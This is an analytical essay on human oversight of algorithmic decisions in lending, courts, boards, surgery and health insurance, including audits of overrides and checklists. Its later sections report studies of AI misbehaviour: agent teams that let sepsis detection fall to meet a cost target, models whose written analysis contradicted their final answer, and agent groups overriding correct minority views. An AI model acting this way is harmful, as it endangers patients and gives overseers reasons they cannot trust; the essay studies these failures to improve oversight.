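*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested what lenders do with more discretion. It studied 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All subscribed to Credit2B, a platform whose neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave about half of these suppliers, chosen at random, a slider set to the recommended limit. The instructions invited them to move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The others saw only the recommended limit.

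Deviations from the recommendations increased 18% more among suppliers with the slider than in the control group. These suppliers made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and did not lend more in total. Late payment then fell 13% more among their customers than among the control group's.

The benefit came from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little data. For public companies and private firms that used social media, suppliers with the slider did no better than the others. Late payment got worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. But orders for suppliers with the slider also grew by 68% more than the control group's, so some of these suppliers were probably accepting more risk to win sales. Asking suppliers for a short written reason could have separated judgments about whether a customer would pay, such as "Their new contract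 starts in March", from attempts to win sales, such as "a competitor has offered them more".

The slider did not require suppliers to deliberate. They could ignore it, and those who used it did not have to explain their adjustments. The platform did not save the adjustments, so Costello and colleagues had to infer them from the amounts lent. Moving the slider also changed the credit report that most suppliers used to document their loans. A file could therefore contain a limit that the model had never recommended, with no record of who had changed it or why.

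The results cover only two months after the change, and the researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Costello also served on the platform's advisory board.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports another randomised experiment, in car lending, in which an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriters and had 6.8% lower default rates. The underwriters did as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex, risky ones. This looks like the opposite of Costello's result, possibly because a supplier may have dealt with a customer for years, while an underwriter may know little beyond the application.

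Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found a pattern that fits this explanation at a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more to the profit from the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, knowledge that is hard to put into a number, such as the story behind a lawsuit. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between the loans could explain part of the pattern.

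### What helps lenders disagree at the right moment

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. Joint decisions were better than those made by people or the algorithm alone. Evaluators were best at disagreeing with the algorithm when its output seemed contradictory, for instance when it recommended a refusal but listed mostly favourable facts.

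In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), Lu said that showing people the machine's rationale hardly changed how often they disagreed with the machine, but made their overrides more accurate. Showing the rationale reduced wrongful refusals without adding many bad loans. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a related experiment with an Asian microloan company, in which people achieved a lower default rate than the machine when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations.

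A lender could turn this into a prompt that reads, "Do the factors the model lists support its recommendation?" The officer can answer from the screen in a few seconds, and a "no" gives a specific reason to look further. Neither experiment required evaluators to answer such a question, so a lender would have to test it.

The closest test in lending of having people judge before they see a score took place at BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose small loans average less than $1,300. A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists decides each application. If they cannot agree, they pass the application to a senior manager or send the officer back for more information, both of which are expensive. Paravisini and Schoar (2012), in *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores*, randomly chose some applications to arrive with a new credit score. For others, the committee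 first recorded an interim decision, knowing that everyone would see the score immediately afterwards.

Committees made more decisions of their own in both groups. In the judge-first group, 75% of the increase came before anyone had seen the score. Paravisini and Schoar argue that the loan officer has met the borrower and knows things that colleagues do not. An officer who expects the score to show that an applicant is weak has less to gain by keeping quiet. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's finding that accountability works best when people know about it before they commit themselves.

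Committees were more productive when they had the score from the start. They spent more time on difficult applications and settled more of them, but the amounts they approved and the default rate stayed the same.

None of these experiments compared lenders who had to write reasons for an override with lenders who did not. Lending has long-standing rules about such records, but there seem to be no randomised trials of them. A lender could run one cheaply. Its software could prompt officers for two specific sentences on overrides with an even application number and nothing on the rest, and analysts could compare defaults a year later. If writing reasons for some cases changed how officers thought about all of them, this comparison would understate the effect, and the lender would do better to assign whole branches to one procedure or the other.

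### Overseeing a biased recommendation

Banks hope their staff will protect fairness as well as accuracy. In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI programmed to be fair or a generic AI that discriminated.

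Gaudeul and colleagues reported at a conference that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

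These people rejected the advice in 45% of cases, so they were not accepting it automatically, but they did not reject the biased advice more often. A bank that monitored only the override rate would have seen the same figure for both systems and might have taken it as proof of independent judgment.

### Monitoring overrides

An override rate becomes useful when a lender separates the two directions and follows the loans. The rates are:

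low-side override rate = approvals below the cut-off ÷ all applications below the cut-off

high-side override rate = refusals at or above the cut-off ÷ all applications at or above the cut-off

The figures below are invented. They assume that the score predicts a 15% default rate for applicants whom the branches approved despite scoring just below the cut-off.

| One year | Branch A | Branch B | Branch C |
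|---|---|---|---|
| Applications at or above the cut-off | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused anyway (high-side) | 40 (4%) | 5 (0.5%) | 45 (4.5%) |
| Applications below the cut-off | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Approved anyway (low-side) | 25 (5%) | 2 (0.4%) | 90 (18%) |
| Defaults that the score predicted among low-side loans | About 4 | Fewer than 1 | About 14 |
| Actual defaults among low-side loans | 2 | 0 | 27 |

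Branch C's officers approved 90 people despite their scores, and nearly twice as many defaulted as the scores predicted. That difference is very unlikely to be chance, so the manager should read those 90 files and look for an excuse that recurs, or for one officer who wrote most of them. Branch A's overrides led to two defaults instead of the predicted four, but that could easily be luck. The bank would need several years of data to know.

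Branch B is the hardest to read, because so few overrides could mean either copying or careful agreement.

The high-side figures are even less informative because, as with detained defendants, nobody finds out how a refused applicant would have behaved. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants officers want to refuse, with a low limit on each loan. It would lose some money on these loans, but it would learn whether its high-side overrides avoid defaults or just turn away good customers.

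Officers can also hide an override by changing the applicant's data. If someone re-enters the café owner's income and her score rises from 610 to 622, above the cutoff, the approval no longer counts as an override. The lender should log each change to the data and each new score. Mortgage lenders collect applicants' race and sex, so they can also compare approval rates between groups with similar scores. If a lender approved 12% of men who scored between 600 and 619 but 6% of women in the same range, it should read both sets of files to see whether officers asked men for explanations that they did not ask of women.

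### Investment advice

Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, an adviser must give retail clients a suitability report, generally before the transaction, explaining how the advice fits their objectives, attitude to risk and ability to bear losses. The detailed rules also require two reasoning steps. A firm must assess whether an equivalent product could meet the client's needs, taking cost and complexity into account. If it recommends switching investments, it must analyse whether the benefits outweigh the costs.

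The report can easily become boilerplate. Software can turn a client's questionnaire into "this fund matches your balanced attitude to risk", which is true of everyone who ticked the same box. A better form would require the adviser to name the closest cheaper or simpler alternative and explain why it was worse for this client. The client could then dispute a specific reason, such as "The index fund costs less, but she needs the money in two years and could not wait out a fall."

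Clients have reason to care whether their adviser has thought about the advice they receive. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with a large European savings bank, described in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*. Customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human banker who had the final say. The banker did not make the advice worse. Customers were more likely to follow it when a banker was involved, especially when the decision was risky, and they were better off as a result.

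The researchers could not attribute this extra trust to customers believing that the banker had improved the advice. Customers might therefore also trust a banker who approves bad advice without reading it. The experiment did not vary what the banker had to write, and no trial seems to have tested whether suitability reports improve advice.

### Company boards

Directors have a strong legal reason to deliberate. Under the business judgment rule, American courts generally do not second-guess a board's decision if the directors acted in good faith, had no conflict of interest and informed themselves first. German company law similarly protects directors who could reasonably believe they had adequate information.

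The best-known failure is the one in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. The board of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting. The directors relied on a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive and had not seen the merger agreement or any study of the company's value. The court held that they had been grossly negligent, even though the sale price was well above the market price. Delaware soon allowed companies to shield directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness.

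The rule rewards a good process, so boards also benefit from appearing to follow one. A board can buy a long valuation report and record in its minutes that it "discussed the matter fully", which gives readers little information about the discussion. If the directors relied on an AI's forecast, useful minutes would name the assumption they questioned, the answer they got and the alternative they rejected. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company officers or on experts chosen with reasonable care. This protection was designed for reliance on people, so a board is probably safer if a named officer has examined the forecast and answers for it.

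No trial appears to have tested whether such duties make boards decide better, and courts mostly see decisions that ended in a dispute. A company makes too few comparable acquisitions to run such a trial, but a bank's credit committee decides hundreds of similar loans a year and could test whether having to name a rejected alternative changes which loans it makes.

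## When an AI writes the reasons or does the deliberating

A credit committee that has to name a rejected alternative can now ask a chatbot for one. Given the loan file, a language model can write in seconds a rationale that cites the café's catering contract, weighs the lease and answers a likely objection. Specific facts in a rationale used to be a fair sign that an officer had read the file, because there was no other way to find them. Now the officer may not have read the file, or even the AI's draft.

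If AI-drafted reasons are accurate, a rejected applicant can still use them to see what to dispute, and an appeal court can check them. But they are poor evidence that a person thought about the case. A lack of thought is also harder to spot behind a fluent paragraph than behind a stock phrase such as "flight risk".

### Two withdrawn court orders

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case. The order also attributed to the law four phrases it does not contain, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record.

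In a letter to the courts' administrators, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a drafting assistant, and that staff had published an early draft without the usual review. The court replaced the order within three days, but the corrected version still cited a case that does not exist. The usual review therefore either missed the invented case or again did not happen.

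In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, threw out Wingate's later injunction against the law and ordered the case moved to a different judge, but imposed no sanction. According to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, one of the appeal judges had asked whether the panel could be sure the invented citations had not influenced the decision. Wingate maintained that the mistakes did not affect the core legal reasoning. Outsiders had no good way to check this, because the order was their only account of that reasoning.

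The second case came from New Jersey, where a law school intern used ChatGPT to research an opinion for Judge Julien Neals. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the opinion misstated the outcomes of some cases it cited, describing motions as denied when courts had granted them. Neals (2025) wrote that the intern had broken an office policy against generative AI and that here too staff had released a draft before anyone reviewed it.

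The two judges chose different remedies. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach a printout of each cited case. Neals put his ban on AI into a written policy and tightened the review. Printouts guard well against invented cases, but a judge can still sign an order with 20 genuine cases attached without weighing any of them. A ban depends on people obeying it, and the intern had ignored both Neals's policy and the law school's. A ban is also hard to define, because both judges use citation-checking software that contains AI.

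### Guidance for judges and certificates from lawyers

In July 2025 the U.S. federal courts received interim guidance on AI, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised in a letter to the Senate. The guidance advises judges not to delegate decisions to AI, to verify everything it produces, and to consider whether to disclose its use. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October 2026, commits the courts to using AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them.

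A judge could sincerely claim to follow these principles after reading an AI's draft, finding it persuasive and signing it. Neither the summary nor that commitment requires judges to reach a view before they read a draft. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the American judiciary's AI task force has made 30 recommendations and may produce more guidance within a year.

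In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas became the first judge to require lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text in a filing, according to Zerlo's *Federal judges and AI*. In the UK, an immigration tribunal saw a considerable increase in fictitious legal authorities during 2025. Chambers' *Digital explainer when is AI use acceptable for legal matters* reports that the tribunal's claim form now requires a statement of truth from the legal representative to curb the increase.

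Counts of fabricated citations cannot show whether such certificates work. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) mentions AI Hallucination Cases, a database maintained by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, but the Administrative Office told the Senate that it did not systematically track incidents nationally. Even a complete count could rise while the certificates do some good, because more lawyers use AI or because opponents check more carefully. A court could learn more by checking the citations in random samples of filings from before and after it introduces a certificate.

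A signature makes someone answerable, which helps a court punish carelessness. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a federal judge who barred a lawyer from a case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 in costs over fictitious citations in three filings. But being answerable does not guarantee that the signer reads carefully. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who found out that a filing contained non-existent quotations. The lawyer removed the punctuation that marked them as quotations but did not correct the filing's mistaken description of the cases. This lawyer was also chair of the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had both a policy on AI and a training programme that more than 200 employees had completed.

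The cases in that filing were real, so a certificate that every cited case exists would have been true. For each case, a better certificate would give the page of the decision that supports the lawyer's claim. An AI can find pages too, but the other side can read the page and check whether it supports the claim.

### Requiring the AI to deliberate

If people let AI do their reasoning, an organisation could try to regulate the AI's reasoning as well. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, by the independent researcher Mamadou Seck, proposes a system called Cognitive Core that divides a decision into nine types of operation. The main test concerned appeals against health insurers that had refused to approve a treatment in advance. In a typical appeal, the system works like this:

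1. It retrieves the evidence, such as the clinical record, the insurer's criteria and the regulations.
2. It classifies the case.
3. It investigates, testing possible explanations against the evidence.
4. It verifies each applicable rule separately.
5. It deliberates, which means comparing the options and recommending one with grounds.
6. It generates a written determination.
7. It challenges that determination from an opposing point of view.
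8. If the challenge finds a weakness, it reflects on whether the flaw is real or the challenge merely applies pressure, then revises or keeps the answer. It can also reflect earlier, to find missing evidence.
9. It governs, which means choosing how much human review the case needs.

Ordinary software enforces part of this order. For example, once the AI has written a determination, the program always runs the challenge. At the lower two of the four review levels, the decision takes effect at once, though people may check a sample later. At the upper two, called gate and hold, the case stops until a person acts.

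The system also keeps a log that reveals tampering. Each entry carries a hash, a short code computed from the entry's content and the previous hash:

hash of entry = SHA-256(previous hash + content of entry)

If someone later edits the fourth entry, its code no longer matches, so the edit can be detected. This protects the record from alteration but doesn't improve the reasoning in it.

Seck compared Cognitive Core with ReAct and Plan-and-Solve, two common ways of prompting a language model to work in steps, on 11 appeals. The paper reports 10 correct answers for Cognitive Core, 6 for ReAct and 5 for Plan-and-Solve, but its case-by-case results add up to 9, 5 and 4.

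| Counted from the case-by-case results | Cognitive Core | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong, but stopped for a person | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, with no warning | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Seck considers the last row the most important, because an organisation can tolerate errors that reach a reviewer in time. But ReAct and Plan-and-Solve could not stop a case, so all their errors were bound to be silent. Cognitive Core stopped seven of the 11 cases. If it had picked those seven at random, it would have had about a 38% chance of catching both of its errors (7/11 × 6/10). Seck also chose the cases to expose the weaknesses that the design addresses, and acknowledges that 11 are too few to estimate accuracy reliably.

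In one of the two errors, compulsory self-criticism made the answer worse but revealed that the case was difficult. A patient had appealed about surgery at two levels of the spine, only one of which met the criteria. In the run that Seck describes in detail, the system first reached the correct answer, a partial approval. It then attacked this answer in the challenge step, decided in the reflection step to revise it, and wrongly switched to full approval. A second challenge also failed, and the system sent the case to a person.

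Seck did not test what reviewers do with the cases they receive. A reviewer who opens a stopped appeal sees a recommendation backed by pages of orderly reasoning, and may simply approve it. The log can show that the AI carried out every step, but the reviewer's own deliberation needs a separate step and record.

### Whether the stated reasoning drives the answer

In one case from the same experiment, the AI's answer contradicted its analysis. An insurer had correctly refused a treatment because the patient had not completed the required course of medication. ReAct and Plan-and-Solve both produced analyses showing that the patient did not meet the criteria, but both then overturned the refusal, Plan-and-Solve after about 19,000 characters of analysis.

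Seck attributes this to a bias towards approval that takes effect when the model gives its answer. Whatever the cause, the analysis did not determine the answer, even though the model wrote the analysis first. Reasons recorded before a decision may therefore not have affected it. One case cannot show how often this happens, and this one was unusually easy to detect because the reasons contradicted the answer. A reader would not notice the same bias if the model's reasons supported approval.

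An organisation can test whether an AI's stated reasons match what determined its answer by rerunning the AI on altered files. If the AI gives the missing medication as the decisive reason, a tester can change the file to show that the patient has completed the course. If the answer stays the same, that suggests the medication was not decisive. The tester can also change something the AI's reasons never mention, such as how urgently the patient's doctor worded the request. If that changes the answer, the reasons left out something that mattered. Each version needs several runs, because a language model can give different answers to the same file.

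Liu's experiment with Chinese judges used the same logic, adding an irrelevant bribe to some versions of a case. It needed many judges because a judge who had already decided one version would remember it when deciding another. An AI can be given each version with no memory of the others, so in this respect its reasoning is easier to test than a person's.

### Teams of agents that check each other

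Another proposal is to have several AI agents review each other's work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, agents had to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no design could do both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

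The teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, software built by teams had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and at most about 5 for the other two.

The researchers then tried assigning a reviewer to each coder, having the coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. They repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with two models.

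It worked better to name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished system and able to change any file. This brought three of the five models back to the single agent's level, but results on the other two were uneven. The most reliable remedy combined the lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They recorded whether any agent tested the complete system, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation held less well in a second task, building a news recommender, where the combined remedy also worked only partly for one model. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent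 ethics lead raised the ethical compliance score of one model's team above that of the single agent.

The study used the single agent's balance between safety and cost as its standard, so it did not measure whether decisions about individual patients were right. All the models came from one company. Still, the results are a reason to test "our agents review each other" before accepting it as a safeguard. An organisation that uses a team of agents should give one of them the whole case and the power to stop it, and name a person who is accountable for the result.

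Discussion among AI agents can also suppress a correct answer. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* cites research by Gu and colleagues on 3,600 medical cases. Groups of agents overrode a correct minority opinion in 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the dataset. Important evidence from early in a discussion was sometimes missing from the final answer. If agents deliberate before they advise a doctor, the doctor should see any dissenting opinion as well as the conclusion.

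### An AI that argues the other side

An AI critic may be more useful when its purpose is to help a person decide. Xu and colleagues propose a "devil's advocate", an AI that argues against the first recommendation. They cite social psychology research that found a consistent dissenter leads a group to consider more alternatives, whereas a unanimous majority encourages people to conform. They also cite a study in which a language model acting as a critic improved people's critical thinking. Their article argues for the design but does not test it.

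The strongest practical argument for using an AI critic is that it can supply knowledge the person lacks. It can name a diagnosis that a junior doctor has never heard of and point to the symptom that fits. In Seck's experiment, the challenge step produced a warning that one wrong answer might have relied too heavily on a doctor's claim of urgency, which gave a reviewer a specific claim to check.

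However, a devil's advocate objects to every recommendation, including correct ones, so its objection is not a sign of error. Like any other deliberation step, it can therefore create more errors than it prevents. It helps only if its arguments are more convincing when the recommendation is wrong, but a fluent language model can argue well for either side.

Xu and colleagues recommend using models that differ substantially, because similar ones may appear to debate while sharing the same mistakes. They also want the person deciding to write a justification. A hospital could go further and require each objection to cite something in the patient's file that the doctor can check. The doctor would record a first judgment, read the objection, and then write which piece of evidence settles the matter, so that the doctor does the deliberating instead of just picking a side after the AI has done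 it.

### What a rule can still ask for

A rule can no longer treat well-written reasons as proof of thought, but it can ask for things that are harder to delegate.

| Requirement | What it can reveal | How people can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of what the AI drafted | Which passages need the closest check | Putting the same notice on every file |
| Short judgment logged before drafting | What the person thought without the draft | Asking a chatbot on another device |
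| Oral explanation without the draft | Whether the person knows the case | Rehearsing an AI's answers |
| Every published version kept | What changed after someone found an error | Making the changes before publication |

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Morgan Lewis' *California Courts Adopt Rule Governing the State's Generative AI Use* (2025) advises lawyers to consider it when they use AI for research or drafting, although the Californian rule does not bind them. A general notice that "AI assisted with this document" will soon be uninformative, since ordinary search and citation tools contain AI. A more useful notice would state, for example, that the AI drafted the summary of the facts and that the judge had chosen the outcome before seeing the draft.

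The logged judgment matters more because that second claim needs evidence. Before a clerk or an AI starts drafting, the judge could save three rough sentences giving the outcome, the fact that decides it and the best argument for the losing side. If the final order reaches a different outcome, the judge would add a line explaining why. Such a log would have given the Fifth Circuit something to compare with the Mississippi order. Delegating the writing reinforced bias in Liu's experiments, and the log would make the judge do some of the thinking first.

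Keeping earlier versions also matters. Wingate removed the faulty order from public view to avoid confusing people, and the appeals court could read it in the record only because the defendants had attached a copy to a later motion. A court can instead mark an order as withdrawn and leave it public.

Oral explanation is the hardest to delegate to an AI, but it also takes the most time, so it suits serious decisions and a random sample of others. A colleague might ask a loan officer, with the AI's draft closed, which fact would have changed the decision or why the second-best option lost. The colleague should judge whether the officer knows the file, not how smoothly they speak. The conversation should take place before the decision takes effect, so that even an officer who studies the file only to prepare for the questions can notice a mistake in time to correct it.

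## Checking whether the step was done or only recorded

A colleague can soon tell whether a loan officer has read a file by asking about it. Most organisations instead count completed forms, but people can fill in a form without doing the step it records. The best evidence on how far to trust such forms comes from surgery, where researchers have watched operations and compared what they saw with the paperwork.

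### Surgical checklists on video and in the record

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, used cameras and microphones to record 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating theatre, then looked up the checklist a nurse had ticked off in each patient's electronic record. The checklist has 28 items in three phases: a sign-in before the anaesthetic, a time-out before the first cut and a sign-out before the patient leaves.

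| Average share of items completed | On video | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in (15 items) | 40% | 80% |
| Time-out (8 items) | 47% | 95% |
| Sign-out (5 items) | 57% | 92% |
| Whole checklist | 47% | 89% |

Every team held a sign-in and a time-out, but on video no team completed more than three quarters of the time-out items. In at least 31 of the 45 records, the nurse had ticked all eight. An auditor who checked only whether the two phases took place would have missed the skipped items. A typical time-out lasted about 40 seconds.

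The video figures may slightly understate how often staff checked each item. Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse silently reading the patient's wristband did not count. Still, speaking aloud is part of the step, because colleagues cannot correct a mistake they do not hear.

In Colorado, over 90% of the hospitals that answered a survey said they had introduced the state's surgical checklist. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues then had theatre staff discreetly observe 854 operations at ten hospitals for *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (2015). Before the first cut, teams confirmed the patient and the procedure in 95% to 99% of operations. They discussed the anaesthetist's concerns in 39%, the expected blood loss in 19% and the expected length of the operation in 16%. Teams completed the items that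 anyone can verify but skipped most of those that call for judgment. Biffl and colleagues acknowledge that some of the skipped items may not have mattered in a routine hernia repair. They also cite a British study of 294 operations, in which official audits recorded checklist use in 95% of cases but observers saw teams share all the required information in only 55%.

Switzerland has three kinds of evidence, although from different hospitals and years.

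| | Time-out | Sign-out |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own estimates, 2010 | 83% say their team does it at least 60% of the time | 47% say so |
| Observers in Basel, 2017 | Nearly every item done in 72 time-outs | Done in 7 of 32 operations (22%) |
| Records of 12 hospitals, 2020–21 | Done in 94% of operations | Done in 86% |

The records look accurate for the time-out, though in Basel staff openly acknowledged the observers in about a fifth of sessions and may have behaved better because of them. Recorded and observed figures differ much more for the sign-out. Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, found that teams in Basel skipped the sign-out mostly because the surgeon or the nurses had already left or the anaesthetist was busy elsewhere. The figure in the hospitals' records is high partly because, in Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach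 (2022), *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, a phase counted as done if the team had completed a single item. Hospitals recorded a complete sign-out in only 71% of operations.

The doctors' estimates come from an anonymous questionnaire that Cullati, Licker and colleagues handed out at a conference (*Implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist in Switzerland*, 2014). Almost half of the doctors said their team rarely or never did the sign-out. An employer can run an anonymous survey like this in an afternoon, and it may get franker answers than the official forms.

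Sometimes the records are enough to check a claim that a step is always done. The University of Gondar Hospital in Ethiopia reported using the surgical safety checklist in every operation. Melekie and Getahun (2015), in *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room*, found a checklist in the records of only 112 of 282 patients, and 71 of those checklists were complete.

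### Doctors who sign an insurer's denials

American health insurers employ doctors to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) summarises the lawsuit that followed. If the figures are right, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for more than 150 doctors.

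Cigna's system, PxDx, compares the procedure code on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna covers that procedure. If they do not match, the claim goes to a doctor to sign. In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients suing Cigna describe doctors rubber-stamping denials in batches. Cigna replies that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and other basic information. It also says the system speeds up approvals.

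Cigna's argument is reasonable if its policy really is a fixed rule, because a doctor's judgment adds little when a test is covered for one diagnosis and not for another. But the denial is then effectively automated, and the patients say Cigna had told them doctors would decide. A doctor who sees only codes also cannot tell when a clinic has entered the wrong one.

In March 2025 the court dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let some of them pursue claims that Cigna breached its duty to act in their interest and broke California's unfair competition law. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026. The trial was set for 30 November 2027.

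The second major case concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care older patients will need after leaving hospital. Patients insured by UnitedHealth allege that the company used it in place of doctors to cut off payment for nursing care. A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth company, said the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The surviving claims are for breach of contract, because the insurance documents promised that clinical staff and doctors would decide.

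In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce evidence about the training, pay, performance evaluations and discipline of the staff who recommend how long care should last, and documents about how the company's AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It did not require the source code. The court thus treated the staff's working conditions as evidence of whether they made the decisions, and an auditor would benefit from asking for the same documents. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class action status, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027. Neither case has yet produced a ruling on how much attention a doctor must give before a signature counts as a decision.

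### Laws that reserve the decision for a clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do so, after reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law therefore requires deliberation, and a reviewer who sees only a procedure code and a diagnosis code would struggle to comply. But it sets no minimum review time and no test of whether the reviewer considered anything. Arizona's law, in force since mid-2026, similarly requires an insurer's medical director to use independent medical judgment before a denial and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

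State insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and these employers cover more than half of Americans with insurance through work. Federal rules instead govern Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older people at issue in the UnitedHealth case. These rules already require insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a suitably qualified health professional review any denial based on medical necessity.

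The rules may still change. *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026) covers state laws on matters from patient consent to bias. Congress was considering AI legislation when KFF published *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* in May 2026. For now, an insurer can follow the wording of such a law by putting a doctor's name on every denial, so whether the law works depends on the checks someone makes.

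### Checks based on the software's logs

| Check | What it can reveal | How people get round it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviews too short for reading the file | Leaving the file open | Almost none |
| Override rate | A sudden change in behaviour | Adding a few harmless overrides | Almost none |
| Similarity of reasons | Copied text | Having a chatbot reword it | Reading the flagged files |
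| First and final judgments | First entries that are guesses or copies | Looking up the AI's answer first | A minute or two per case |
| Direct observation | Skipped items and inattention | Behaving well while watched | The observer's time |
| Re-review of a sample | Wrong decisions that nobody appealed | Choosing the easy files | A full second review |
| Seeded cases | The share of known errors caught | Learning to recognise planted files | Writing realistic files |

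**Time per case** can show that someone signed a file too quickly to have read it. Most adults read about 250 words a minute, so a 3,000-word file takes around 12 minutes, and someone who signs it after 40 seconds has not read it. A radiologist may recognise a broken wrist in that time, so an auditor should compare people who handle the same kind of case. Setting a minimum time is a mistake, because staff who must spend five minutes on a file can wait without reading it. A log of which documents they opened is harder to satisfy by waiting. If a reviewer signs files in batches, the auditor should divide the total time by the number of files.

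**The override rate** is the easiest figure to collect and the easiest to misread. Suppose four invented reviewers each handle 1,000 cases.

| Reviewer | AI errors | Overrides | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, catches 70% of errors | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Careless, catches 20% | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Overrides 14 cases at random | 20 | 14 | Probably none |
| Careful, with a better AI | 5 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |

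The careful reviewer with a better AI has about the same override rate as the careless reviewer, and the person who overrides at random has the same rate as the careful reviewer in the first row. An auditor therefore can't interpret a low rate without knowing how often the AI was wrong, and a high rate isn't proof of care. The rate is more useful as a warning. If an update makes the AI worse and the override rate doesn't change, the manager should find out whether people are still checking its output.

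**The similarity of written reasons** can reveal copying. One simple measure breaks each text into overlapping runs of three words and compares them:

similarity = runs found in both texts ÷ distinct runs found in either text

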